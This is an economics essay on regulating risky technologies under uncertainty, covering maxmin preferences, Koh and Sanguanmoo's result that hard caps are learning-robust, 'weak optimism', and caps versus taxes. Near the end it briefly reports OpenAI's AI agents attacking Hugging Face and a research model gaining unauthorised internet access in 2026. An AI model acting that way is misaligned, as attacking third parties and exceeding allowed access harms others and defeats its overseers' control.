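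The person in their model ranks acts, each of which specifies a lottery with known odds for every possible state of the world. She can compare any two acts, and her ranking is consistent. It is continuous, so a small enough change in the odds never reverses a strict preference. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, she ranks it at least as high. These conditions are standard in theories of rational choice.

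Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom. If a person prefers act f to act g, the standard axiom requires her to prefer a coin toss between f and any third act h to the same toss between g and h. Their replacement, certainty-independence, requires this only when h is constant, meaning that h gives the same lottery in every state.

Certainty-independence replaces the standard independence axiom to allow for hedging. One of Ellsberg's examples has two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black, and nobody knows the mixture in urn B. Many people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from urn B, but would rather bet on either colour from urn A. If a fair coin decides which colour to back in urn B, the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains, which is as good as a bet on urn A. These people therefore prefer the coin toss to either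 bet on urn B alone. The standard axiom rules out this preference, because it requires a mixture of two equally good bets to be just as good as each of them. Certainty-independence does not, because it applies only to mixtures with a constant bet, and neither bet on urn B is constant.

Gilboa and Schmeidler add an axiom of uncertainty aversion. If a person is indifferent between two acts, she must like any mixture of them at least as much as either one. They then prove that a person satisfies all these axioms exactly when she ranks acts by

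V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Here u is her utility function, C is a closed and convex set of priors, and E_P is the expectation under the prior P. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, her preferences determine C uniquely. Suppose C contains every probability of red in urn B from 0.3 to 0.7, and winning is worth 1. A bet on red or on black is then worth 0.3, but the coin toss is worth 0.5.

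The example also shows why maxmin is compatible with the complete class theorem, which applies to one decision problem at a time. Each choice between the two urns can be consistent with some prior, but, as with Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, no single prior is consistent with them all. A maxmin regulator may likewise act on a different least-favourable prior in every problem, just as the least-favourable prior in the estimation problem changes with the number of trials.

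How cautious such a person is depends on C, her set of priors, whose size the axioms don't fix. She uses cost-benefit analysis if C contains a single prior, and considers only the worst state if it contains every possible prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler recover Wald's criterion by interpreting C as the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, but in their theorem C comes from the person's own preferences, so nobody can check it against the facts. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator falls between these extremes, because all the priors in her set assign the same probabilities to the state.

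## Uncertainty about what the developer will learn

A regulator who cannot predict how a developer will learn can use Wald's method. She guesses which learning process would be worst for her, finds the best rule against it, and checks that the rule does no worse against any other process. Koh and Sanguanmoo follow these steps and arrive at a hard cap, which passes the check because of their assumptions about the developer.

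### What the model assumes

The model has the two states, irreversible levels and common prior described earlier. Society's payoff, v, is zero at level zero. It always rises with the level in the beneficial state and always falls in the harmful one. The model therefore leaves out technologies that are useful in moderation and damaging in excess in both states, such as antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistance.

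In the model, the developer sees all the regulator's evidence and may have more of its own. It may also know more about how informative the next test will be. Its belief can rise gradually or jump, as long as it follows Bayes' rule. The model excludes cases where the regulator has evidence the developer lacks, such as classified intelligence.

A rule sets the tax that the developer owes at each level where it might stop. The tax can depend on anything the regulator has seen by then. The developer may refuse to take part, which leaves the level at zero. The tax cannot depend on the true state, so the model has no liability for harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo exclude liability because the regulator can learn the truth in both states only if the technology goes far enough to reveal it, and by then any harm has happened. This is a good reason to exclude it for irreversible disasters, but it is less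 convincing for moderate harms that a firm could pay for.

The most important assumption links the developer's payoff, u, to society's:

u = g(v), where g is increasing and convex.

The function g is convex if its slope never falls as v rises, so the developer gives gains at least as much weight as losses. In the running example, g has a slope of 1 for gains and k for losses, so it is convex when k is at most 1. A firm with limited liability also has a convex g, because its losses stop growing once it is bankrupt. So does a firm that is less averse to risk than society.

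Convexity rules out any firm that is more cautious than the regulator. Suppose a firm captures a tenth of the benefit and bears a fifth of the harm. It ignores most of the harm but even more of the benefit, so it wants only half the level society wants. At even odds it stops at 0.25, where society's expected payoff is 0.094 instead of 0.125, and a cap cannot make it go higher. Firms whose ideas are easy to copy may well be in this position.

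The common prior matters less than it might seem. A developer with k = 1/2 that starts out more pessimistic than the regulator, with a prior of 0.2, also stops at 0.25, and the guarantee fails again. But people who build new technologies are probably more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and excessive initial optimism does not undermine the guarantee in the running example. The cap limits how far the developer can go, and if it stops early, the regulator would be even less optimistic given the same evidence.

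In the September 2024 version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo assumed only that each side's payoff has a single peak and that, at any fixed belief, the developer wants a level at least as high as society does. These assumptions are enough to prove the result if the regulator learns nothing. If both sides learn, a developer could want a higher level at every fixed belief but still be less willing than society to continue for the sake of later evidence, a possibility that convexity rules out.

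### The most that any rule can guarantee

Suppose the developer never learns anything beyond what the regulator sees. Whatever rule it faces, its choice of level then depends only on evidence that she also has, so she could have made the same choice herself. Her expected payoff cannot exceed what she would get by controlling the level directly:

guarantee of any rule ≤ payoff when the developer knows only what she knows ≤ max over ℓ of E[v(θ, ℓ)].

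Here θ is the state, and ℓ is any stopping plan that uses only the regulator's evidence. The first inequality holds because a guarantee is the lowest payoff over all learning processes, and this process is one of them.

In the running example the regulator sees no evidence, so a plan is a single level. The best level is still 0.5, with an expected payoff of 0.125. No tax, subsidy, ban or mixture of them can guarantee more than that.

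### Why a cap achieves it

Suppose the regulator sets a cap at 0.5 with no tax below it. A developer with k = 1/2 that learns nothing wants level 1, so it stops at the cap, and the expected value for society is exactly 0.125.

A developer that does learn something may stop earlier, at some level l below 0.5. Let μ be its belief when it stops. It must be pessimistic enough to want no more of the technology even if it had nothing further to learn, since otherwise it could simply carry on. In the running example this means that μ/(1 − μ) is at most l. At that belief, society's payoff from stopping at l exceeds its payoff from going on to the cap by

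(0.5 − l) × [(1 − μ)(0.5 + l) − μ].

Because μ is at most l(1 − μ), this difference is at least (0.5 − l)(1 − μ)/2. That is positive, so every early stop benefits society.

The total follows from comparing the actual developer with one that always goes to the cap, whatever it learns. Society would expect 0.125 from a developer that always goes to the cap, because the developer's possible beliefs average to the prior. The actual developer differs only by sometimes stopping early, and each early stop improves on 0.125.

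For example, suppose the developer runs a private test when it reaches level 0.2. With probability one quarter there is an accident, which proves the technology harmful. Otherwise the developer's belief rises to two thirds. After an accident, the developer stops at 0.2, where the harm is 0.04 instead of the 0.25 at the cap, a reduction of 0.21. Without an accident, it continues to the cap of 0.5. Society's expected payoff is 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.21, or about 0.178.

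At a belief of two thirds, the cap prevents level 1, which society would want. But the regulator can't see the test, so if she lets the developer go further whenever it claims to be confident, she can't tell a developer with strong evidence from one with just enough to justify carrying on for its own benefit.

The result also depends on having no tax below the cap. If the regulator adds a charge of 0.4 per unit, a developer that learns nothing stops at 0.2, although society would still like it to continue, and the expected payoff falls to 0.08.

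This argument assumes very little about the developer. The developer must never stop while a higher level would be worthwhile even without further information, but it need not plan well or predict correctly what it will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the guarantee holds for such developers even if they are short-sighted or mistaken, provided that the regulator does not learn and the developer's payoff has a single peak.

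### Comparing the two when both learn

If the regulator also learns, she may want to continue past the level that looks best at her current belief, because the next level may bring useful evidence. Comparing the levels each side prefers at a given belief is then not enough to tell who would stop first. Koh and Sanguanmoo's comparison lemma shows that if both have the same information and the same range of levels to choose from, the developer never stops before the regulator would, apart from ties.

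To see why, compare stopping now with any plan for going on. Let v₁ be society's payoff from stopping now if the technology is beneficial, and v₀ its payoff from stopping now if it is harmful. Let w₁ and w₀ be the corresponding averages under the plan. Going on raises the payoff in the beneficial state and lowers it in the harmful one, so the regulator favours it if the expected gain covers the expected loss:

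μ(w₁ − v₁) ≥ (1 − μ)(v₀ − w₀).

The function g converts society's payoffs into the developer's. Both payoffs in the beneficial state are higher than both payoffs in the harmful state, so g is at least as steep over the gain as over the loss. It therefore scales the gain by at least as large a factor as the loss, and the inequality still holds.

The plan may also leave the final level uncertain. This uncertainty can only make continuing more attractive to the developer, because the average value of a convex function is at least as high as its value at the average. So whenever the regulator favours a plan for continuing, the developer does too. If the developer finds no such plan worthwhile, the regulator would also stop.

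In the running example the lemma is almost obvious. If the whole expected harm would not make the regulator stop, half of it will not make the developer stop. The general version is more useful because it holds for any learning process, including those with sudden jumps, whereas earlier results on risk aversion and experimentation assumed particular processes.

Suppose the regulator sets the cap at the point where she would stop if she controlled the level herself and had only her own evidence. If the developer reaches the cap, society gets what it would have got under her direct control. If the developer stops earlier, the lemma implies that she would also stop if she knew what it knows. Stopping is then at least as good for society as any plan for continuing within the cap, including her own. The developer is also willing to take part, because going to the cap is worth at least as much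 to it as doing nothing.

Society therefore does at least as well under the cap as under direct control, whatever the developer learns. Since no rule can guarantee more, the cap is learning-robust. This is the first half of Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1. The second half extends the result to unknown developer preferences and needs almost no further proof because the cap's height does not depend on g.

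### The least-favourable learning process

Under the cap, society does worst when the developer learns nothing beyond the regulator's evidence. The cap and this learning process form a saddle point, as the cap and the uninformed developer did in the smaller game, where the choice was between a tax and a cap.

The developer's private knowledge was the original reason for concern, but under a cap it can only help society, because the developer uses it to stop early when the news is bad. An uninformed developer is therefore the worst case. Without the cap, some kinds of partial learning would lead the developer to go too far. The flat tax of 0.25 per unit also yields 0.125 against a developer that learns nothing, so it is another best response to the least-favourable process. It fails the final check because its payoff is lower under some other processes.

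The regulator still has to choose the level of the cap, using an ordinary cost-benefit calculation based on her own evidence. The results below are for the running example when the highest possible level is 2 and she sees no further evidence.

| Prior probability that the technology is beneficial | Height of the cap | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.067 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
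| 60% | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 80% | 2 (no restriction) | 0.8 |

Two regulators who use the same worst-case method could therefore set very different limits, or none at all. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a mistaken prior. If the regulator starts from 50% and sets the cap at 0.5, someone who puts the probability at 20% will expect society to lose 0.1 when the developer reaches the cap. Because forecasts of the worst AI risks differ so widely, the choice of prior may matter more for AI than the choice between a tax and a cap.

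### How the cap responds to evidence

An adaptive cap is a limit that rises or falls with the regulator's own evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo define it as the stopping point the regulator would choose if she controlled the technology and saw only that evidence. In making this choice, she would account for the value of learning more before she decides.

Suppose that in the running example, public test results arrive when the technology reaches level 0.25, and are equally likely to raise everyone's belief to two thirds or lower it to one third. After good results, the regulator wants level 1, so she raises the cap from 0.5 to 1, and society's expected payoff is 0.333. After bad results, she wants no more than 0.25, so she halts development there, and the expected payoff is 0.042. The guarantee is the average of these two payoffs, 0.1875, which is 50% higher than without public testing.

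She may even allow a higher level than she would otherwise choose in order to see the results. If they arrive only at level 0.6, going that far and then responding to them has an expected payoff of 0.147. This is better than stopping at 0.5, so she first sets the cap at 0.6. She would go up to about 0.68 for these results. Beyond that, the extra harm in the bad case outweighs the value of what she learns.

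Lowering the cap prevents further increases, but it cannot bring the technology back down if it has already passed the level the regulator now prefers. In the last example, bad results leave society at 0.6 when it would prefer to be at 0.25.

In the 2024 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo stress that the cap should move only when the regulator's own belief changes. A developer's claim that its private tests went well should not raise the cap unless the regulator can check the results. If she can, they become part of her evidence and the cap may rise. Rules that require firms to publish test results therefore raise the guarantee directly.

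The cap can also rise without new evidence. In one extension, a breakthrough may turn a harmful technology into a safe one as development proceeds. The regulator becomes more optimistic because a breakthrough has had more chances to occur, so the cap rises. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* also adds learning by waiting, in which case the rule with the best guarantee limits how fast the level may rise.

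### Random caps and reports

Randomizing the cap to keep the developer guessing can lower the payoff that the regulator can guarantee society. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin to choose between a cap of 0.25 and a cap of 0.75. A developer that learns nothing develops up to whichever cap is chosen, and society's expected payoff is 0.094 in both cases. A fixed cap of 0.5 guarantees more, although the average cap is the same.

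Asking the developer what it knows does not raise the guarantee either, because under the least favourable learning process the regulator has already seen everything the developer could report. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no combination of random rules and reports can raise the guarantee, because the upper limit from direct control still applies. Randomising does help in some other models, including Libgober and Mu's model of a monopolist who does not know what its customers will learn.

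These results concern only the guarantee. If a developer has strong private evidence, a rule that gets the developer to report it might do much better than the cap.

### Developers that choose how much to learn

In another extension, the developer decides how much to spend on learning instead of receiving information automatically, and the regulator does not know how much learning costs. The cap still gives the best guarantee. The worst case is now a developer for which learning is too expensive to be worthwhile, and any learning that does occur benefits society.

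However, a cap can discourage that learning. In the running example with k = 1/2 and a maximum level of 2, an unregulated developer that cannot learn expects a payoff of 0.25 for itself. If it could find out the state before starting, it would expect 1, so knowing the state is worth 0.75 to it. Under the cap, knowing the state raises its expected payoff only from 0.1875 to 0.25, a gain of 0.0625. The guarantee is unaffected, because it already allows for a developer that learns nothing. But a regulator who thinks safety research is cheap and useful should count the weaker incentive to learn as a drawback of the cap.

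### A tax with the same guarantee

A cap is not always needed when the developer has private information. Koh and Sanguanmoo show this for a developer that does all its learning before it starts, when the regulator knows its preferences but not how well informed it is. The regulator can use a tax whose rate changes with the level of the technology. For each level, she finds the belief at which society would want to stop there, and sets the rate equal to what a little more of the technology would be worth to a developer with that belief.

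In the running example this charge is l/(1 + 2l) per unit. It starts at zero, reaches 0.25 at level 0.5, where it equals the flat tax, and rises to 0.4 at level 2. With this charge, the developer chooses the level society wants at every belief. If the developer knows the state from the start, society expects 1 under this tax and 0.25 under the cap.

A tax can also work when information arrives during development, if the regulator knows the learning process. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite results by Kruse and Strack showing that a suitable tax achieves the best possible outcome if the developer's current belief contains everything relevant to predicting its future beliefs. The right tax is sensitive to the details of the learning process, so a regulator who gets those details wrong may choose a poor tax.

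In the running example, a tax remains an option even when the learning process is unknown, because the rising charge guarantees 0.125, the same as the cap, however information arrives. Under the charge, the developer weighs gains against harms at each level as society does, but multiplies both by (1 + l)/(1 + 2l). This factor falls as the level rises, so the developer gives later levels less weight than society does. If the developer goes beyond 0.5, it must expect later gains large enough to cover the earlier losses even after this reduction. Society does not reduce these gains, so it also expects to be at least as well off as at 0.5. If the developer stops before 0.5, its belief is so low that society would not want to go on to 0.5 either.

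Theorem 1 therefore shows that no policy has a better guarantee than a cap, though other policies may have an equally good one. At least in this example, uncertainty about what the developer will learn does not rule out a well-designed tax. But the regulator has to know the developer's preferences to design one. The rising charge assumes that the developer counts half of the harm. If the developer counts only a quarter and learns nothing, it goes to about 0.78 and society's expected payoff is 0.086, while the cap still yields 0.125.

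## How learning can make an uncapped technology more dangerous

Private learning helps society under a cap, but without one, the developer may keep going on evidence too weak to justify a higher level from society's point of view. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. They reply that, without strict regulation, a little learning can leave society worse off than no learning.

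### Weak optimism

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the dangerous kind of learning "weak optimism". The developer learns only through bad news, which proves that the technology is harmful and makes the developer stop. As long as no bad news comes, the developer grows more confident, but only just fast enough to stay willing to continue, even though a regulator with the same belief would stop.

In the running example, suppose there is no regulation and the developer counts half the harm. Without further information, it would stop at level 1. Under weak optimism it learns nothing before that point. From there on, its belief at each level l is the lowest one at which it would still want that much of the technology:

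μ = l/(1 + l).

Bayes' rule then determines how often bad news must arrive. Let S be the probability that a harmful technology reaches level l undetected. Since the odds were even at the start, a developer that has seen no bad news believes the technology is harmless with probability 1/(1 + S). This equals the earlier expression when S = 1/l.

| Level reached without bad news | Developer's belief | Chance that a harmful technology gets this far undetected | Level society wants at that belief |
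|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 91% | 10% | 5 |

The developer is right to become more confident, but at every step it has already gone twice as far as society would like.

Suppose the highest possible level, L, is 2. A beneficial technology never produces bad news, so the developer takes it all the way and society gains 2. If the technology is harmful, there is a 50% chance that the developer finds out between levels 1 and 2, which adds 1 to the average harm. Otherwise it reaches level 2 and does harm of 4, which adds another 2. Society's expected payoff is half of 2 minus half of 3, or −0.5. For any L of at least 1, the payoff is

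(1 − L)/2.

With partial learning, society's expected payoff falls by 0.5 for each unit added to the maximum level, L, and reaches −4.5 when L is 10. A developer that learned nothing would stop at level 1, where society's expected payoff is 0, while one that learned the truth at the start would give society L/2. Partial learning can therefore be worse for society than either ignorance or full knowledge.

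A short calculation shows that no other learning process could do more damage here. Let G be the expected gain, which is the same for the developer and society, and H the expected harm that the developer counts. The developer's payoff is G − H. Society suffers twice that harm, so its payoff is

G − 2H = 2(G − H) − G.

The developer can always ignore what it learns and stop at level 1, so G − H is never below 0.25. The technology is beneficial only half the time, so G is never above L/2. Society's payoff is therefore at least 0.5 − L/2, its payoff under weak optimism.

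Weak optimism reaches this minimum because the developer takes every beneficial technology to the maximum but gains nothing from the information it receives. Koh and Sanguanmoo divide the developer's reward for continuing into the value of more technology at its current belief and the value of what it will learn. Under weak optimism, both are zero from level 1 onwards. The developer will continue even if it expects no useful evidence, so the same process works on a developer that is short-sighted or doubts that further development will teach it anything.

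### The general result

Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 4 extends this reasoning beyond the running example. It assumes that the regulator learns nothing, which they regard as a fair approximation of the short run or of a slow regulator. It also assumes two states, and is the only result in their paper that would need to change if there were more. If the developer's after-tax payoff is still an increasing and convex function of society's payoff, the worst learning process is the weak optimism matched to that after-tax payoff.

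In the proof, nature chooses how far the developer goes and what it believes when it stops. The developer's beliefs must average to the prior, and it must be willing to continue or stop at each point. Suppose the developer sometimes stops while it still thinks the technology might be beneficial. Nature can replace that stop with more weak optimism. The developer is indifferent between stopping and continuing, and by the comparison lemma society does no better and may do worse. In the worst process, only conclusive bad news stops the developer before the maximum. Nature delays that news as long as it can while keeping the developer willing to continue, because a harmful technology does more damage the further it goes.

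This can matter even when the developer's interests differ only slightly from society's. The table shows society's expected payoff in the running example for developers that count different shares of the harm.

| Share of the harm the developer counts | No learning | Weak optimism, L = 2 | Weak optimism, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.123 | 0.043 | −0.40 |
| 75% | 0.111 | −0.11 | −1.44 |
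| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| 25% | −1 | −1 | −13 |

A developer that ignores only a tenth of the harm causes almost no loss to society if it learns nothing. But under weak optimism, the loss is noticeable at L = 10 and grows without limit as L rises. Finding that the externality is small therefore does not show that regulation is unnecessary.

The second half of Theorem 4 covers a regulator who doesn't know the developer's preferences either. If harms outgrow benefits as the level rises, any policy without a hard limit has a guarantee that falls towards minus infinity as L increases. This result has little to do with learning, because the proof uses a developer so reckless that it goes almost to the maximum with no information. The running example is better evidence that learning itself is dangerous, because there the developer's preferences are known and fixed.

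A regulator who cannot impose a cap, perhaps for political reasons, can use the theory to compare weaker policies. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if one policy makes the developer more risk-averse than another does, the first policy's worst case is at least as good as the second's. A more cautious developer needs more confidence to reach any given level, so by then bad news must have exposed more of the harmful technologies. This also explains the improvement from the bottom row of the table to the top.

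### A tax that is right only at the start

The flat tax of 0.25 per unit makes an uninformed developer stop at 0.5, as society wants. Under this tax, the developer wants level l only if it believes the technology is safe with probability at least (l + 0.25)/(l + 1). A learning process like the one above can therefore keep the developer going past 0.5. The developer learns nothing before level 0.5, and then bad news arrives just often enough that, as long as none has come, its belief stays at that minimum. A harmful technology reaches level l undetected with probability 0.75/(l + 0.25).

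Society's expected payoff is then −0.04 if L is 2 and −1.76 if L is 10, compared with 0.125 under the cap. The tax fails because it is the same for every unit, while the expected harm the developer ignores per unit changes with the level and the developer's belief. At level 0.5 the developer ignores 0.25 of expected harm per unit, which equals the tax. If it reaches level 2 without bad news, its belief is 75% and it ignores 0.5 per unit, twice the tax. At level 10 it ignores about 0.68 per unit.

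These figures are upper bounds on what the tax can guarantee, because Theorem 4 does not apply to it. At very low levels the tax is larger than the harm the developer ignores, so the developer becomes more sensitive to small losses than to small gains, and its payoff is no longer a convex function of society's. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo described a period of no learning followed by this kind of bad news as the worst case for a linear tax. In the later version they say more cautiously that, when convexity fails, the worst process still consists of bad news if the levels each side wants change smoothly with belief, but it may not keep the developer indifferent throughout.

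Even so, the tax is better than no regulation. The earlier calculation, adjusted for the tax, shows that society's payoff cannot fall below −0.375 when L is 2 or −2.375 when L is 10, compared with −0.5 and −4.5 without regulation. The rising charge does better still, guaranteeing at least 0.125.

### When the developer is slightly less risk-averse

The running example assumes that the developer ignores some of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a developer that suffers all of it but is less averse to risk than society. Consumption is e^(al) if the technology is beneficial and e^(−bl) if it is harmful, where a and b are positive. The regulator and developer have constant relative risk aversion, with coefficients γ_R and γ_D, both above 1. Under weak optimism, society's loss grows without limit as L rises if and only if

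(γ_R − 1)/(γ_D − 1) > 1 + a/b.

The condition compares two rates. As the level rises, the damage to society from a harmful technology grows at rate b(γ_R − 1), while the chance that the technology is still undetected falls at rate (a + b)(γ_D − 1). If the damage grows faster, the expected loss has no limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo state the result for linear taxes that satisfy the theorem's condition, but no positive linear tax does so here, so in effect the result describes an unregulated developer.

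With a and b set to 1 and the regulator's coefficient set to 2, the dividing line is a developer coefficient of 1.5. If the developer's coefficient is 1.6, society's payoff levels off at about −3. If it is 1.4, the payoff falls exponentially and without limit. The payoff is −1 divided by consumption, so having no technology gives a payoff of −1, and a payoff of −3 is as bad as a certain fall in consumption to one third of its starting level.

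Whether the loss has a limit matters much less for technologies with a more ordinary range of effects. Suppose the odds are even and the technology can multiply or divide consumption by at most about 20 (an L of 3). If the developer's coefficient is 1.6, weak optimism is then as bad for society as a certain loss of 40% of consumption, which would still be a catastrophe. If the coefficient is 1.4, the equivalent loss is 61%. When L is 10, so that consumption could change by a factor of 22,000, the equivalent losses are 62% and 94%.

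In this example, learning causes the entire loss. At even odds, neither the regulator nor either developer would want any of the technology if there were nothing to learn. The developer begins only because it is reassured when no bad news arrives early on. The cap with the best guarantee would therefore be zero, effectively a ban.

### Do rare disasters produce weak optimism?

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that weak optimism is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. Their examples are a financial crash from new instruments, a pandemic from research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals. Each day without a disaster is mild evidence of safety, while a disaster would be conclusive evidence of danger. They also cite computer scientists who expect safety tests on sufficiently capable AI agents to be either dangerous or uninformative.

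That explains why bad news might be conclusive and why its absence is reassuring, but not why bad news should arrive only once the developer is ready to stop, and then at exactly the rate that keeps the developer going. A simpler process gives a fairer test. Suppose that a harmful technology produces conclusive bad news at a constant rate r per unit of development, starting at level zero, so that the technology reaches level l undetected with probability e^(−rl). The table shows the results in the unregulated running example when L is 10.

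| Rate of bad news, r | Level the developer reaches if no bad news comes | Society's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 | 10 | −3.9 |
| 0.4 | 10 | −0.68 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.0 |

At a rate of 0.3, society does nearly as badly as in the worst case. The developer goes through a stretch where the technology does not look worthwhile given its current belief, but it continues because it expects the evidence ahead to be useful. A large loss can therefore occur without the precise timing of weak optimism, but only if the rate is roughly between 0.29 and 0.43. Above that range, bad news exposes most harmful technologies before they do much damage. Below it, disasters are so rare that their absence provides little reassurance, and the developer stops soon after level 1, so rarity alone is not enough to make learning dangerous. The range would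 be different for another prior or another developer. For example, a developer that cared less about harm would need less reassurance to continue.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider weak optimism consistent with the behavior of many scientists at the leading AI companies, who worry about the dangers of their work but carry on anyway. But this behavior is equally consistent with companies carrying on, whether or not they are learning anything, because they bear little of the harm or fear losing to a rival.

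### Near-misses and outside tests

Real technologies usually give some warning before a disaster. If a near-miss reveals the danger beyond doubt, it has the same effect as raising the rate of bad news in the table. Raising that rate from 0.3 to 0.5 turns a loss of 3.9 into a gain of 1.2. But raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 turns a negligible loss into a large one, because the developer is more reassured by having had no near-misses. Without a cap, better warning systems can make society worse off until they become good enough.

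Most near-misses are less conclusive. Suppose the developer's confidence rises as it does under weak optimism, but a warning only halves the odds that the technology is beneficial. The developer still stops after a warning, because its belief is too low for the level it has reached. Society's expected payoff is −(ln L)/2, or about −0.35 when L is 2 and −1.15 when L is 10, compared with −0.5 and −4.5 when the news is conclusive. Weaker warnings have to be more frequent for their absence to be equally reassuring, so a harmful technology reaches level 10 only once in 100 times instead of once in ten. But false alarms are also common, so a beneficial technology reaches level 10 only once in ten times. These results assume that the developer treats a near-miss as bad news. A company that takes a contained accident as proof that its safeguards work will become more confident and continue.

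Outside testing is most useful before development begins. Suppose an independent laboratory can detect half of all harmful technologies at the start and never raises a false alarm. A technology that passes has a two in three chance of being beneficial, and the developer would take it to level 2 without learning anything more. If weak optimism then begins at that level, society's worst case when L is 10 improves only from −4.5 to −4. The improvement is small because passing a moderately good test makes the developer bolder, which offsets much of the benefit. The test would have to detect 90% of harmful technologies to bring the worst case up to 0.

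OpenAI's conduct in 2026 looks more like a response to graded warnings than to conclusive bad news. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training through feedback) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, and let other work resume case by case under new controls. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October after fixing flaws that its own tests had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Koh and Sanguanmoo's main model does not include such repairs or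 anything learned during a pause. METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators that had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, said they had not verified the fixes. If the repairs removed the known faults but not the underlying danger, OpenAI may have resumed with more confidence than the evidence justified.

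## When worst-case reasoning favours a tax or a random cap

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator knows the probability that a technology is harmful but not what its developer will learn, and no rule guarantees her a better worst-case outcome than a hard cap. If she is uncertain about something else, the same worst-case criterion can favour a flat tax, a two-rate charge or a randomly chosen cap. Most work on this choice starts from Martin Weitzman's 1974 cost-benefit comparison, in which the regulator assigns a probability to everything she does not know.

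### Weitzman's formula

Suppose a firm gains tq − cq²/2 from using a quantity q of some technology, and this use does aq + hq²/2 of harm to everyone else. As q grows, the firm's gain from one more unit falls at the rate c, and the harm from one more unit rises at the rate h. The firm knows t, but the regulator knows only its mean, T, and variance, σ².

The regulator can fix the quantity or charge a flat tax per unit. The best fixed quantity is (T − a)/(c + h). The best flat tax leads to the same quantity on average, but the firm uses more when t is high and less when t is low. If t is ε above average, the firm uses ε/c more under the tax and no more under the fixed quantity. The best increase for society is ε/(c + h), which is smaller than ε/c because each further unit does more harm than the last.

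The tax therefore overshoots and the fixed quantity falls short, and the first error is h/c times the size of the second. An error of size e costs society (c + h)e²/2. Subtracting the average cost of one error from that of the other gives Weitzman's formula:

advantage of the tax = σ²(c − h)/(2c²).

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) states that a pollution regulator should set a price if the marginal benefit curve for pollution control is flatter than the marginal cost curve, and a quantity if it is steeper. This rule still holds when several jurisdictions suffer from each other's pollution, as long as their uncertainties are independent.

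If c is 1, the tax is better by a quarter of σ² when h is 0.5, and the fixed quantity is better by half of σ² when h is 2. More uncertainty about t widens the gap between the two instruments but never changes which is better. Harm that rises steeply near a threshold favours a fixed quantity, even without worst-case reasoning.

The formula assumes that any uncertainty about the harm is unrelated to t. If a is also uncertain and has covariance s with t, the tax's advantage falls by s/c. A tax lets the firm use more when its gain is high, which is a mistake if the harm tends to be high at the same time.

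### Kaplow and Shavell's reply

Weitzman compared a fixed quantity with a flat tax. Kaplow and Shavell objected in 2002 that the comparison depends on considering only these two policies, and that a sufficiently flexible tax can do better than either (recounted in Kang 2026, *Prices vs. Quantities*).

In the example, the regulator could charge the firm aq + hq²/2, the full harm from whatever quantity it chooses. The firm's payoff is then the same as society's, so it raises its use by ε/(c + h), the best amount for society. This charge beats the fixed quantity by σ²/(2(c + h)), which is σ²/6 when c = 1 and h = 2, whereas the flat tax was worse than the fixed quantity by σ²/2. So steeply rising harm may be a reason for a steeply rising tax rather than a cap.

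The regulator has to know the harm from each quantity to set this charge. If harm is related to t, she also has to know how the two are related, because a firm that chooses a large quantity reveals that its t is high. The best schedule could then take almost any shape.

### When nobody knows who causes the harm

Kang asks what the regulator should do without that knowledge. In the model, the many users of a product differ in how much of it they want and how much harm they cause per unit. The regulator can estimate demand from what people buy, and she knows the average harm per unit across users, but she doesn't know which users cause it. She can't find out by asking them, because the harm falls on others and each user would give whichever answer led to better terms. She can set any schedule of charges, including an infinite charge beyond some quantity.

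Under any such schedule, people who want more of the product use at least as much as people who want less. The worst case for the regulator is that nearly all the harm comes from a tiny group of the heaviest users. If the average harm per unit is m, then

worst-case total harm = m × the largest quantity anyone uses.

A tax on moderate users lowers their benefit from the product without lowering this figure. The regulator should therefore cap the quantity anyone can use and leave use below the cap untaxed. Kang proves that no other outcome has as good a guarantee. For a product that people either use or don't, the choice is between a ban and no restriction.

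Suppose each user's private surplus, after paying for the product, is tq − q²/2, with t spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the average harm is 0.08 per unit. An unregulated user chooses q = t. Lowering the ceiling reduces worst-case harm at a rate of 0.08 and private surplus at a rate of (1 − ceiling)²/2, because it affects only users who want more than the ceiling allows. The two rates are equal at a ceiling of 0.6. Private surplus is then 0.156 on average and worst-case harm is 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048, so the guarantee is 0.108.

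An alternative is a flat tax of 0.08, equal to the average harm. It leaves the heaviest user at 0.92 and reduces worst-case harm only to 0.074. It guarantees about 0.090, barely more than the 0.087 from doing nothing, and no other flat tax does noticeably better.

| What the regulator knows about harm per unit | Guarantee with no rule | Tax of 0.08 | Ceiling of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its average | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
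| Heavier users do more, or the same | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Heavier users do less, or the same | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.122 |

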